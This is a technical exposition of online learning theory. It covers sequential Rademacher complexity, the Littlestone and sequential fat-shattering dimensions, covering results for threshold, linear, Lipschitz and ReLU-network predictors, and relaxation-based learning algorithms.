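The gain depends on how fast the sequential entropy grows as the tolerance δ shrinks. The table gives the rates that follow from the two bounds, omitting constants.

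| Sequential entropy at tolerance δ | Bound from one tolerance | Bound from chaining |
|---|---|---|
| d ln(1/δ) | √(d ln n / n) | √(d/n) |
| 1/δ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/δ² | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) ln n |
| 1/δ⁴ | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) |

In the second row, an infinite class reaches the same 1/√n rate as a finite one, but the constant can be large. If the entropy is exactly 1/δ, the best single tolerance gives a bound of 3/(2n)^(1/3), and chaining gives 24/√n. At 10,000 rounds these are 0.11 and 0.24, and chaining gives the smaller bound only after about a million rounds.

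Rakhlin and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. Provided that R_seq(F) is at least 1/n, the chaining bound on the worst tree is at most

8 (1 + 4√2 (ln(en²))^{3/2})

times R_seq(F), even with the stricter covers that must match every step within the tolerance. Chaining can therefore miss the true rate by no more than a power of ln n. At n = 10,000, however, the multiplier is about 3,900, so the result is informative about rates and not about the size of the complexity in a problem like the mail provider's.

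## Threshold rules on a line

A threshold rule outputs 1 when its input is at least θ and 0 otherwise, like a bank that lends to anyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off. The class of all such rules on the interval from 0 to 1 has only one parameter, yet it shows the largest possible gap between learning from independent data and learning from adversarial data. A learner soon finds a good cut-off from independent examples, but when an opponent picks each input after seeing the previous label, ten thousand examples help the learner no more than one does.

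### Independent inputs

The classical measure of richness for a class of yes-or-no predictors is its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can receive either answer, but if a < b, no threshold answers 1 at a and 0 at b.

The classical Rademacher complexity measures how well thresholds can fit random signs on a fixed sample. If the points are in increasing order, a threshold outputs 1 from some position onwards, so its fit is the sum of the signs from that position to the end. The largest such sum behaves like the highest point of a random walk of n steps, which is about √(2n/π) − ½ on average. At n = 10,000 this is about 79, and dividing by n gives a complexity of about 0.008. By symmetrisation, the test error exceeds the training error by at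 most 0.016 on average, even for the threshold with the largest gap.

Learning is faster still if some threshold labels every input correctly. Suppose the learner places its cut-off at the smallest input labelled 1 so far. It errs on a new input only if that input has label 1 and is smaller than all earlier inputs labelled 1. Among n + 1 independent inputs, the smallest one with label 1 is equally likely to be in any position, so the learner errs on the last input with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

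### The bisecting opponent

The opponent now chooses the inputs. It starts at 1/2, moves left after a label of 1 and right after a label of 0, and halves the step each time. This extends the depth-two tree from the opening section to any depth. The table shows one of the 16 paths through the first four rounds.

| Round | Input | Label | Thresholds that fit all labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 < θ ≤ 1/2 |
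| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 < θ ≤ 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 < θ ≤ 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 1 | 3/8 < θ ≤ 7/16 |

Each input is the midpoint of the remaining interval, so either label leaves half of it. The interval never becomes empty, so for every sequence of signs, some threshold rule equals 1 at exactly the inputs with a plus sign. The sequential Rademacher complexity is therefore 1/2 for every n.

The minimax regret is also exactly 1/2, for the same reason as at depth two. A deterministic learner does worse, because the opponent can make it wrong in every round while some threshold still fits all the labels. So assuming that the data are realisable, meaning that some rule in the class is perfect, doesn't help.

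The opponent needs ever finer inputs. By round 40, consecutive inputs differ by about 10⁻¹². The standard 64-bit number format has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values between 0 and 1, so an opponent who keeps halving this set can continue for 61 rounds. The complexity is 1/2 at every n when the inputs form a true continuum, but even 61 forced mistakes are a lot for a rule with one parameter.

### Littlestone's dimension and algorithm

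Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and θ is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, which gives 1,024 distinct rules. The opponent starts at 512, where half the rules answer 1 and half answer 0, and then keeps choosing inputs that halve the remaining rules. After ten rounds only one rule remains, so the opponent cannot halve the set again.

The *Littlestone dimension* d of a class of yes-or-no predictors is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The VC dimension is defined the same way but allows only one input per level of the tree, so it is never larger than d. For the 1,024 thresholds, d is at least 10 because of the halving tree, and at most 10 because a tree of depth 11 has 2,048 paths, each of which needs its own rule. In general, c thresholds have dimension log₂ c, rounded down.

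Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that d is exactly the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee on realisable data. His learner, the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*, keeps the set V of predictors that have made no mistakes so far. When an input x arrives, it splits V into the predictors that answer 0 at x and those that answer 1, then predicts the answer of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension.

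The learner makes at most d mistakes because each mistake lowers the dimension of V, which starts at d and cannot go below 0 while V contains the true predictor. Suppose that V has dimension k. The two parts cannot both have dimension k, because joining their trees of depth k under a root labelled x would give a tree of depth k + 1 for V. So at least one part has a smaller dimension, and such a part remains after a mistake. Conversely, an opponent who follows a tree of depth d can contradict every prediction for d rounds.

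If the first input to the 1,024 thresholds is 300, for instance, 300 rules answer 1 and 724 answer 0. The two groups have dimensions 8 and 9, so the algorithm predicts 0. If that prediction is wrong, 300 rules remain and the algorithm can make at most eight more mistakes.

The halving algorithm of the previous section, which follows the majority, would make the same choice. The two algorithms can differ when a small group of predictors is harder to tell apart than a large one. Suppose that 1,000 of the remaining predictors answer 0 and have dimension 1, while 16 answer 1 and have dimension 4. The halving algorithm predicts 0, and if that is wrong, it can make up to four more mistakes. Littlestone's algorithm predicts 1, and if that is wrong, it can make at most one more.

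The algorithm is improper, meaning it need not play a member of the class, and this can matter. In the previous section's example, each function on [0, 1] equals 1 at a single point. This infinite class has dimension 1, and the algorithm predicts 0 everywhere until its only mistake reveals the point. A deterministic learner that always plays a member of the class consistent with the past has to predict 1 at some point. In every round, the opponent can show the learner's current point and label it 0, so the learner is always wrong. Dawid and Tewari note that, for this kind of reason, picking the predictor with the fewest past errors can fail online even for a learnable class, although it always works for learnable classes on independent data.

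Few exact values of d are known, and computing d for a class given as an explicit list is hard in general. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, found exact values for rules that answer 1 between two cut-offs. Their formula gives 18 mistakes on 1,023 points, compared with the 20 one might expect from two binary searches. The natural learner waits for an input with label 1 and then searches for each end separately. On 7 points, an opponent can force it to make five mistakes, while an optimal learner makes at most four. Daga and Ramu also give an optimal learner that runs quickly, but it makes more mistakes on average than the natural learner on random inputs.

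In one sense, thresholds are the only obstacle to learning yes-or-no rules online. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, define a threshold sequence of length k as predictors h₁,…,h_k and inputs x₁,…,x_k such that hᵢ(xⱼ) = 1 exactly when i ≤ j. They give a short proof, by repeated halving, that a class containing such a sequence has Littlestone dimension at least log₂ k, rounded down. They also recall an older converse, that a class of dimension d contains a threshold sequence of length at least log₂ d, rounded down. A class therefore has infinite dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long threshold sequences.

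Many useful classes do. Any classifier that compares a continuous score with an adjustable cut-off contains the thresholds. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls classes of finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived" for this reason, and *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that people usually read Littlestone's theorem as a negative result. (A later section shows how some randomness in the inputs rescues thresholds.)

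### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, where every rule may make mistakes, Littlestone's algorithm fails because one wrong label can permanently remove the best predictor from V. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz addressed this problem in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) by running many copies of the algorithm in parallel.

Each copy, or expert, has a fixed set I of at most d rounds. In rounds outside I, it predicts what Littlestone's algorithm would predict. In rounds in I, it predicts the opposite and then removes from V the predictors that disagree with that prediction. It does not use the labels. For any f in the class, the labels f(x₁), f(x₂), … are realisable, so Littlestone's algorithm would make at most d mistakes on them. The expert whose I contains exactly the rounds of those mistakes agrees with f in every round.

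The number of experts is the number of ways to choose at most d rounds out of n. On any tree, each expert's predictions form a covering tree, which gives the *sequential Sauer–Shelah bound* on exact covers. For n ≥ d ≥ 1,

N(0, F, n) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d} (n choose i) ≤ (en/d)^d.

The classical Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of patterns on a fixed sample by the same sum, with the VC dimension in place of d. For the single-point functions, d = 1 and the sum is n + 1, the size of the cover constructed explicitly in the previous section. Rakhlin and colleagues prove the bound directly for covers on trees and extend it to predictors that take more than two values.

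Exponential weights over these experts then has expected regret of at most

√(ln N(0, F, n) / (2n)) ≤ √(d ln(en/d) / (2n)),

which is of order √(d log n / n).

This is no improvement for the 1,024 thresholds, because the class itself is a smaller list of experts. Running exponential weights on it directly leads to at most 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The new bound is for classes much larger than 2^d. For example, the class of mail filters that block at most ten addresses, out of an unlimited number of possible ones, is infinite and has dimension 10. At n = 10,000, the bound uses at most about 2.7 × 10³³ experts for this class, and the regret is at most 0.062, or 620 extra mistakes.

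Some of this regret is unavoidable. An opponent can take a tree of depth d on which the class produces every pattern, show the input at each node it reaches n/d times in a row with random labels, and then follow the branch of the majority label. Every learner is wrong half the time on average. Some member of the class agrees with the majority in every block, and in a block of k rounds it makes about √(k/(2π)) fewer mistakes than the learner on average. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, each block has 1,000 rounds and the expected regret is about 126 mistakes. The best guarantee is therefore between about 126 and 186 for the 1,024 thresholds, and between 126 and 620 for the address filters. In general, the lower bound on regret per round is of order √(d/n), which is a factor of √(log n) below the upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues named closing this gap as their main open question.

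### Removing the logarithm

For independent data, covers that allow some error had removed the corresponding logarithm long before. By Haussler's lemma, for any fixed sample of n points and any δ, a class of VC dimension d has a list of at most (C/δ)^d patterns such that every predictor agrees with one of them on all but a fraction δ of the points. (C is a constant that does not depend on the class and may change from one formula to the next.) This bound does not depend on n. Chaining, which combines covers at many tolerances, then gives √(d/n), because the entropy is at most d ln(C/δ). The exact cover has an entropy of up to d ln(en/d) and does not shrink when a coarse approximation is enough.

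The usual proof of Haussler's lemma builds a cover by picking as many predictors as possible that are pairwise far apart. This proof doesn't work on a tree, because two predictors can be far apart on one path and identical on another. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) leaves open whether covers of size (C/δ)^d exist for online data. It avoids the question by replacing the list of experts with a probability distribution over experts.

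Alon and colleagues define a *fractional cover* of size γ as a distribution over experts such that, for every f and every sequence of inputs, an expert drawn from it has probability at least 1/γ of agreeing with f in all but δn rounds. The uniform distribution over an ordinary cover with γ members is one example. To build a smaller fractional cover, they choose d/δ rounds at random, take the exact cover for those rounds alone, and draw one of its experts. The expert predicts in every round but can revise its list V only in the chosen rounds.

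For any given f, one expert in this small cover matches f in all the chosen rounds. With probability at least 1/2 over the choice of rounds, this expert also matches f in all but δn rounds of the whole sequence. The chance of drawing that expert is one over the size of the small cover, so γ is at most (C/δ)^d. For the address filters with δ = 0.1, the construction chooses 100 rounds, and the small cover has about 2 × 10¹³ members instead of 2.7 × 10³³.

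The argument that bounds the complexity has to change too. For a finite list, the proof shows that random signs are unlikely to correlate strongly with any member. A distribution may involve far more than γ experts, so we can't guarantee this for all of them. Alon and colleagues show instead that the experts with a strong correlation have a total probability below 1/γ. The experts close to f have a total probability of at least 1/γ, so at least one of them has a weak correlation, and its bound carries over to f. With this change, chaining works at all scales and the minimax regret is of order √(d/n), which matches the lower bound. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so we can't use it to work out how far below 620 the figure for the address filters may go.

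This regret bound came out of work on sampling from a stream that reacts to the sampler, such as traffic data from drivers who follow the advice of the app that collects it. Alon and colleagues prove that if a family of sets has Littlestone dimension d, a random sample of order d/ε² items gives the frequency of every set in the family to within ε with high probability, however long the stream is. This guarantee can fail when d is infinite, as it is for thresholds. The opponent can bisect again, moving right whenever the sampler keeps an item and left whenever it discards one, so that every kept item lies to the left of every discarded one. Some cut-off then has the whole sample below it, even though only 1% of the stream is below it if the sampler keeps 1% of the items.

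### A finite list after all

*A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, October 2026) proves that covers of the kind Alon and colleagues had been looking for exist. For every class of Littlestone dimension d, every n and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a list of at most (C/δ)^d experts such that, on every sequence of inputs, each f in the class agrees with some expert in all but δn rounds. The same list works for every sequence, whereas the covering trees in the sequential covers of Rakhlin and colleagues may depend on the whole tree of possible inputs.

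Shao and Tao also show that the exponent d cannot be lowered. For each d they construct a class that needs more than (1/(4δ))^d experts at every δ below 1/4, once n is large enough. The single-point functions illustrate the case d = 1. If δ = 0.01 and the rounds cycle through 99 points, any two of the 99 corresponding functions disagree in 2 of every 99 rounds. This fraction is more than 2δ, so no expert can be within δ of both functions, and the cover needs at least 99 experts.

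The proof starts, like that of Alon and colleagues, with experts that revise only in randomly chosen rounds. A single set of rounds that worked for every f would have to be larger, and the list of experts would grow by a factor of order (log(1/δ))^d. Using about log(1/δ) smaller sets instead reduces that factor to log(1/δ). Shao and Tao remove the remaining factor by letting experts share their early predictions. They keep fewer opening sequences and give each a limited number of continuations. Once the construction has identified a particular f, a continuation can switch to following it exactly.

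The construction is random and succeeds with positive probability against any opponent. To get a fixed list, Shao and Tao treat it as a finite game. Some fixed strategy must always win this game, because otherwise some opponent could defeat every possible sequence of random choices, and the probability of success against that opponent would be zero.

The theorem also applies to real-valued predictors, with error averaged over rounds and the sequential fat-shattering dimension (the counterpart of d that requires a margin) as the exponent. This answers a question that Rakhlin and colleagues left open about root-mean-square covers whose size does not depend on n. Ordinary chaining, without fractional covers, now gives √(d/n) for yes-or-no predictors. Shao and Tao do not address how to compute the experts efficiently, so the result does not supply a practical learner.

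### More than two labels

When the labels come from a large or infinite set, such as the words of a language, the Littlestone dimension still uses binary trees, with two different labels on the branches at each node. But the experts of Ben-David and colleagues no longer work well. Each expert predicts the opposite label in rounds where Littlestone's algorithm is assumed to make a mistake, and with more than two labels there is no single opposite. Using a separate expert for each alternative makes the number of experts grow with the number of labels.

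Hanneke and co-authors avoided this in 2023 with experts that use the true labels. Each expert again has a set I of at most d rounds, and keeps the predictors that match the observed labels in those rounds. For every f, some expert is wrong in at most d of the rounds in which f is right. This led to regret of order √(d log(n/d) / n) for any number of labels. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, October 2026) removed the logarithm by proving that the regret is at most a constant times √(d/n) whenever n ≥ d, even with infinitely many labels. This again matches the lower bound.

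Their cover is fractional, like that of Alon and colleagues, but one-sided. It limits the number of rounds in which f is right and the expert is wrong, but not the number in which the reverse is true. The table compares the four covers. When a cover is a distribution, its size is γ.

| Cover | Form | Rounds in which an expert may fail f | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Finite list | None | (en/d)^d |
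| Alon and colleagues | Distribution | δn disagreements | (C/δ)^d |
| Shao and Tao | Finite list | δn disagreements | (C/δ)^d |
| Ashkezari and Ben-David | Distribution | δn rounds with f right and the expert wrong (δ ≥ d/n) | (2e/δ)^d |

One-sidedness does not hurt the regret, since extra correct answers only help, but it is a problem for chaining, which needs successive approximations of f to be close to each other. Two experts that both satisfy the one-sided condition may be right in quite different rounds.

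Ashkezari and Ben-David solve this by swapping the order of play, as in the previous section. The learner then knows the distribution of the next label and follows the expert most likely to be right. That expert's chance of being right becomes the benchmark for the round. Over n rounds, an expert can beat the benchmark by much only by luck, which is improbable. So if f does at least as well as the benchmark, an expert that is rarely wrong where f is right is unlikely to be right in many rounds where f is wrong, because its score would then be far above the benchmark. Predictors that do worse than the benchmark have no effect on the bound.

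Sequential Rademacher complexity cannot give a useful regret bound here, as a class of threshold predictors shows. Let the predictor with cut-off θ > 0 output 0 when x < θ and θ when x ≥ θ. On realisable data, the first non-zero label is θ, so the Littlestone dimension is 1 and a learner who predicts 0 until then makes at most one mistake. When the true label is 0, the loss is 1 exactly when x ≥ θ. The losses therefore contain all the ordinary thresholds, and their sequential Rademacher complexity is at least 1/2 for every n. The general regret bound is twice this complexity, so it is at least 1 per round, while the theorem of Ashkezari and Ben-David gives a constant times 1/√n.

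## Linear and Lipschitz predictors

A threshold rule jumps from 0 to 1 at its cut-off, and the bisecting opponent exploits that jump at ever smaller distances. Predictors that change gradually leave the opponent much less to exploit. For weighted sums of two features, the complexity at 10,000 rounds is 0.0100 on the worst tree and about 0.0089 on the worst fixed sample, compared with 0.5 and 0.008 for thresholds.

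### Weights and inputs in a unit ball

Let every input x be a vector of length at most 1, and let F contain the functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, where ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up. On a path through a tree, write Sₙ = Σₜ εₜ xₜ(ε). The sum to maximise is then ⟨w, Sₙ⟩, which is largest when w points in the direction of Sₙ, so

R_seq(F; x) = (1/n) E‖Sₙ‖.

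This is the average distance covered by a random walk, divided by n. The opponent chooses the line along which each step goes, knowing the whole walk so far, and a coin decides between forwards and backwards. The squared distance is

E‖Sₙ‖² = Σₜ E‖xₜ‖² + 2 Σ_{s<t} E[εₛ εₜ ⟨xₛ, xₜ⟩].

Consider one of the cross terms. The first t − 1 signs determine xₛ, xₜ and εₛ, but εₜ is still a fair coin, so the term averages zero however xₜ depends on the past. This leaves E‖Sₙ‖² ≤ n. The average distance is therefore at most √n, and

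R_seq(F) ≤ 1/√n.

Rakhlin and Sridharan compare this with independent inputs of length 1 from a symmetric distribution, for which the complexity is at least 1/√(2n). Dependence therefore raises the complexity by at most a factor of √2, and often by less. In the plane, the opponent can always choose a step perpendicular to Sₜ₋₁. By Pythagoras, the squared distance then grows by exactly 1 per round, and the complexity is exactly 1/√n. If the inputs are fixed before the coin flips, the complexity is largest when half of them lie on each axis, which gives about 0.89/√n for large n. With n or more coordinates, this gap disappears, because n fixed perpendicular inputs also give exactly 1/√n.

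The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound, and *kernel methods* rely on this. They replace x with a longer, possibly infinite list of features φ(x), such as squares and products of the original coordinates, so that a circular boundary becomes a linear one. If ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ R and ‖w‖ ≤ B, the complexity is at most RB/√n.

### A dimension with a margin

The Littlestone dimension asks whether a class can answer both 0 and 1 at each node. For real-valued predictors we also need to ask how far apart the two answers are. The *sequential fat-shattering dimension* fat_α(F) is the depth of the deepest tree x for which there is a tree s of numbers such that, for every path ε, some f in F satisfies

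εₜ (f(xₜ(ε)) − sₜ(ε)) ≥ α/2 for every t.

At each node, the function's value must be at least α/2 above the threshold sₜ if the path continues with a plus, and at least α/2 below it if the path continues with a minus. For 0/1 predictors with α = 1, the threshold is always ½ and the definition reduces to the Littlestone dimension.

For the unit ball, the random-walk bound gives the dimension exactly. Suppose F meets the dimension's condition at scale α on a tree of depth k. Then on every path, some f has Σₜ εₜ f(xₜ) ≥ kα/2 + Σₜ εₜ sₜ. The last sum averages to zero over the random signs, so after dividing by k, the complexity on this tree is at least α/2. It is also at most 1/√k by the random-walk bound, so k ≤ 4/α². A tree with k perpendicular unit inputs, bars at 0 and weights of ±1/√k reaches this limit if there are enough coordinates. The dimension at α = 0.1 is then 400.

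With a single weight w between −1 and 1, the opponent can show the input 1 every time and bisect the range of w by moving the bar, until the remaining interval is narrower than the margin α. Each of the 2ᵏ paths needs its own weight, and these weights must be at least α apart, so k is at most log₂(1 + 2/α). This limits k to 4 at α = 0.1 and to 10 at α = 0.001.

Thresholds also have finite dimension if we replace the jump with a ramp of slope L. Rakhlin and colleagues use this example to show how little smoothing is needed. Two ramps whose cut-offs are less than α/L apart always differ by less than α, so the dimension is at most log₂(1 + L/α). Lending rules that go from 0 to 1 over a thousandth of the score range have dimension at most 13 at α = 0.1, while abrupt rules have infinite dimension.

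Under the absolute loss, a class is online learnable exactly when fat_α(F) is finite for every α > 0. To show that finiteness is enough, Rakhlin and colleagues bound the size of covers that match every step within α:

N_∞(α, F, n) ≤ (2en/α)^{fat_α(F)}.

The proof extends Littlestone's way of splitting a class. It rounds all values to a grid of spacing α and groups the functions by their value at the root. If two groups with values at least two grid steps apart both had the full dimension, we could join their trees under the root, with a threshold halfway between the two values, and get a deeper tree than the dimension allows. So at most two groups keep the full dimension, and their values are adjacent on the grid. One label halfway between these values works for both groups. Every other group has a smaller dimension, and induction on the depth of the tree completes the count.

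In the other direction, Rakhlin and colleagues prove

R_seq(F) ≥ (1/(4√2)) sup_α α √(min{fat_α(F), n}/n),

so the complexity cannot tend to zero if the dimension is infinite at some margin.

### Lipschitz functions

A function is *1-Lipschitz* if its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Some fairness rules use this condition to require that similar people receive similar scores. Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) show in *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* that for 1-Lipschitz functions of m features, each between 0 and 1, the sequential fat-shattering dimension at scale α is of order α^(−m).

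The dimension is at least this large because the domain contains a grid of about (1/α)ᵐ points spaced α apart. At each point, a Lipschitz function can go up or down by α/2, whatever it does at the others. The grid is a fixed set of inputs, so the ordinary fat-shattering dimension, which allows only one input per level of the tree, is of the same order. An adaptive opponent therefore gains at most a constant factor that depends on m.

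Every function in the class is within δ, at every input, of some function in a fixed list whose entropy (the logarithm of its size) is of order δ^(−m). Substituting this entropy into the chaining integral gives the following upper bounds on the rate of the complexity, omitting constants.

| Features m | Bound on complexity | Growth in n that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
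| 2 | n^(−1/2) ln n | a little over 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

For three or more features, no better rate is possible, because at α = n^(−1/m) the dimension is of order n and the lower bound above is also of order n^(−1/m). With ten features and 10,000 rounds, n^(−1/10) is about 0.4. The ordinary dimension is just as large, so the rate is equally slow for independent data.

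### Composing with another function

Predictions often pass through another function φ, such as a loss or the next layer of a neural network. If φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is at most L in absolute value, the classical complexity on a fixed sample grows by at most a factor of L, a property called *contraction*. For trees, Rakhlin and colleagues prove a weaker version, with an extra factor of order (ln n)^{3/2}, provided that R_seq(F) is at least 1/n. The logarithms appear because the proof uses covers. Applying φ to an α-cover of F gives an Lα-cover of φ∘F, which chaining turns into a bound on R_seq(φ∘F). Relating the covers back to R_seq(F) requires the converse of the chaining bound, whose multiplier is about 3,900 at n = 10,000.

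Convex losses avoid this extra factor, as explained in the section on finite classes, but neural networks do not. In each layer of the networks that Rakhlin and colleagues consider, every unit takes a weighted sum of φ applied to the previous layer's outputs. If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to at most 1, the number of units in the layer doesn't matter, because mixtures of functions are no more complex than the functions themselves. But the contraction step and a factor of 2 for negative weights together multiply the bound by about 7,800 per layer at n = 10,000 rounds, even when L = 1. The result proves that such networks are online learnable, but it gives no useful guarantee at that n.

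Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021), in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning*, remove the logarithms for many classes. Ordinary chaining takes the worst function at each tolerance and adds up these worst cases, although no single function may be the worst at every tolerance. A *majorizing measure* is one probability distribution μ over number-valued trees, used at all tolerances together. For a function f and a path ε, let B_δ(f, ε) be the set of trees within δ of f along that path. The cost of f on ε is

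(1/√n) ∫₀¹ √(ln(1/μ(B_δ(f, ε)))) dδ,

and the complexity is at most a constant times the highest cost of any function on any path. The maximum now comes after the integral, so a function that is expensive at one tolerance can make up for it at another.

A good μ is hard to construct directly. Block and colleagues therefore use fractional covers, the distributions that Alon and colleagues introduced for yes-or-no predictors. They build a random tree from the root down. The label is usually halfway between the two neighbouring values that keep the full dimension, and occasionally it is some other value at random. Whenever f takes one of the other values, the dimension of the remaining functions falls, so the random tree needs only a limited number of lucky guesses to stay close to f. The size of the resulting cover does not depend on n, and after a refinement that removes a further logarithm,

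R_seq(F) ≤ (C/√n) ∫₀¹ √(fat_δ(F)) dδ.

If fat_δ(F) is at most cδ^(−p) with p < 2, this bound is tight up to a factor that depends only on c and p. Contraction then also holds without logarithmic factors, so R_seq(φ∘F) is at most a constant times L R_seq(F). Classes that meet this condition include yes-or-no predictors of finite Littlestone dimension, Lipschitz functions of one feature, and linear functions of a fixed number of features. The unit ball with unlimited coordinates does not meet it, because its dimension is 4/δ², which corresponds to p = 2, and the integral diverges. Cutting the integral off at a small tolerance gives a bound of order ln n/√n, so for linear functions the random-walk calculation gives a smaller bound than the general theory.

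### From a bound to an algorithm

In *Relax and Localize* (2012), Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan showed how to turn such bounds into learners. An optimal learner would weigh each immediate loss against the exact value of the rest of the game. A *relaxation* is an easier-to-compute upper bound on that value.

For the unit ball, it is enough to consider linear losses. If the loss is convex with slope gₜ at the learner's prediction ⟨wₜ, xₜ⟩, then its excess over the loss of any fixed w is at most ⟨wₜ − w, zₜ⟩, where zₜ = gₜxₜ. Assume that |gₜ| ≤ 1, so that ‖zₜ‖ ≤ 1, and write Zₜ = z₁ + … + zₜ. The best fixed w has total linear loss −‖Zₙ‖. A relaxation Rel is *admissible* if

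Rel(z₁,…,zₙ) ≥ ‖Zₙ‖, and

Rel(z₁,…,zₜ₋₁) ≥ inf_{wₜ} sup_{zₜ} {⟨wₜ, zₜ⟩ + Rel(z₁,…,zₜ)} for every t.

Suppose the learner always chooses a wₜ for which the second inequality holds. Its total regret is at most its total linear loss plus Rel(z₁,…,zₙ). By the second inequality, the last round's loss plus Rel(z₁,…,zₙ) is at most Rel(z₁,…,zₙ₋₁). Repeating this step for each earlier round shows that the total regret is at most Rel( ), the value before any data arrive.

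To find a candidate, keep the past as it is and replace the future with a tree and random signs. Symmetrisation puts a factor of 2 on the future part, which leads to

sup_x E‖2 Σ_{s>t} εₛ xₛ(ε) − Zₜ‖ ≤ √(‖Zₜ‖² + 4(n − t)).

The cross terms have vanished again, and the tree with them. For the unit ball we can even replace the 4 with 1 and use

Rel(z₁,…,zₜ) = √(‖Zₜ‖² + n − t).

At t = n this equals ‖Zₙ‖, as required. For the other condition, let A = ‖Zₜ₋₁‖² + n − t + 1 and choose

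wₜ = −Zₜ₋₁/√A.

Then, for every z of length at most 1,

⟨wₜ, z⟩ + √(‖Zₜ₋₁ + z‖² + n − t) ≤ ⟨wₜ, z⟩ + √(A + 2⟨Zₜ₋₁, z⟩) ≤ ⟨wₜ, z⟩ + √A + ⟨Zₜ₋₁, z⟩/√A = √A.

The first step uses ‖z‖ ≤ 1, and the second holds because the square root lies below its tangent at A. Since √A is the relaxation one round earlier, the condition holds.

The total regret is therefore at most √n. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best weights by at most 100. Under the absolute loss, the general lower bound R_seq(F) is also 1/√n per round when there are at least two coordinates, so no learner can guarantee lower regret.

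The rule is a gradient method because zₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Under the absolute loss, it adds xₜ to a running total when the prediction was too low, subtracts xₜ when it was too high, and scales the total to get the next weights. With 10,000 rounds and a first input of length 1, the weights after one round have length 0.01.

Rakhlin and Sridharan use the same approach to derive mirror descent, the counterpart of this method for other norms. They also recover exponential weights for finite classes by replacing a maximum over predictors with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For a class of finite Littlestone dimension, *Relax and Localize* gives a relaxation that adds up a weight for every pattern of labels the class can produce on the inputs so far. A pattern's weight decreases with its past errors and increases with the Littlestone dimension of the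 set of predictors that fit it. The framework lacks a general recipe for finding a relaxation that is both tight and efficient to compute.

### ReLU networks with exact labels

Total regret of order √n is unavoidable when labels can be random. But if some function in the class fits every label exactly, the total loss may stay bounded however long the game lasts. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) prove such a bound in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* for sums of k ReLU units a·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩), with the output clipped to [−1, 1], where x has d features and |a|, ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are all at most 1.

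Under squared loss, some learner has a total loss of O(k²(ln d)⁴) over any number of rounds. When d is much larger than k², an adversary can force any learner to have a total loss of Ω(k² ln(d/k²)). For a single unit, an efficient learner has a total loss of at most a constant that does not depend on the number of features.

By contrast, a learner that must predict every value exactly can keep making mistakes, however many rounds there are. Two units with bounded weights and biases can form a small step that rises from 0 to c over a distance c and then stays flat. For any number of rounds, an opponent can choose c small enough that these steps act like thresholds with labels 0 and c, and then force mistakes by bisection. Each wrong answer counts as a full mistake under the indicator loss, but confusing 0 with c adds a loss of only c² under squared loss.

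Doron-Arad and colleagues turn this observation into a general bound. Let N(F, δ) be the size of an ordinary cover of F, with the distance between two functions measured by their largest loss against each other at any input, and define

Φ(F) = ∫ log₂ N(F, δ) dδ,

where the integral runs from 0 to the largest distance between two functions in F. Suppose the opponent shows an input at which two labels are still possible and the loss between them is γ. At tolerances well below γ, no member of a cover can be close to functions on both sides, so a cover of size N splits into parts of sizes N₀ and N₁. This gives log₂ N₀ + log₂ N₁ ≤ 2 log₂ N − 2. On at least one side, Φ is therefore smaller by an amount proportional to γ. Since Φ cannot fall below zero, the gaps along some path add up to at most a constant times Φ(F), and the smallest total loss that a learner can guarantee obeys the same kind of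 bound.

For the networks, the proof obtains the slow growth in d by using Φ for small gaps and the sequential fat-shattering dimension for large ones, since Φ alone is not enough. The resulting learner is not efficient. Under Gap-ETH, a hardness assumption about approximate logical satisfiability, no polynomial-time proper learner for networks with two or more units can achieve total loss much below d. This does not rule out an efficient improper learner.

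For Lipschitz functions of m features and loss |ŷ − y|^q, the total loss can stay bounded only if q > m. Under squared loss, it can therefore stay bounded with one feature but not with two. Even when the total loss is infinite, some learner's loss per round still tends to zero.

### Linear functions under other norms

The Euclidean ball treats all directions alike. If the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1 while the inputs keep Euclidean length at most 1, the class is much smaller. Its dimension at margin α is of order 1/α up to logarithms, instead of 4/α², as long as there are enough features. More generally, Bullins and colleagues let the weights lie in the unit ball of the p-norm, (Σᵢ|wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1, and the inputs in the unit ball of the norm dual to the q-norm. For p < q, set

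θ = 1/p − max{0, 1/q − 1/2}.

With d features, the sequential fat-shattering dimension is then, up to logarithmic factors,

min{α^(−1/θ), d (1 + max{0, ln(1/(αd^θ))})}.

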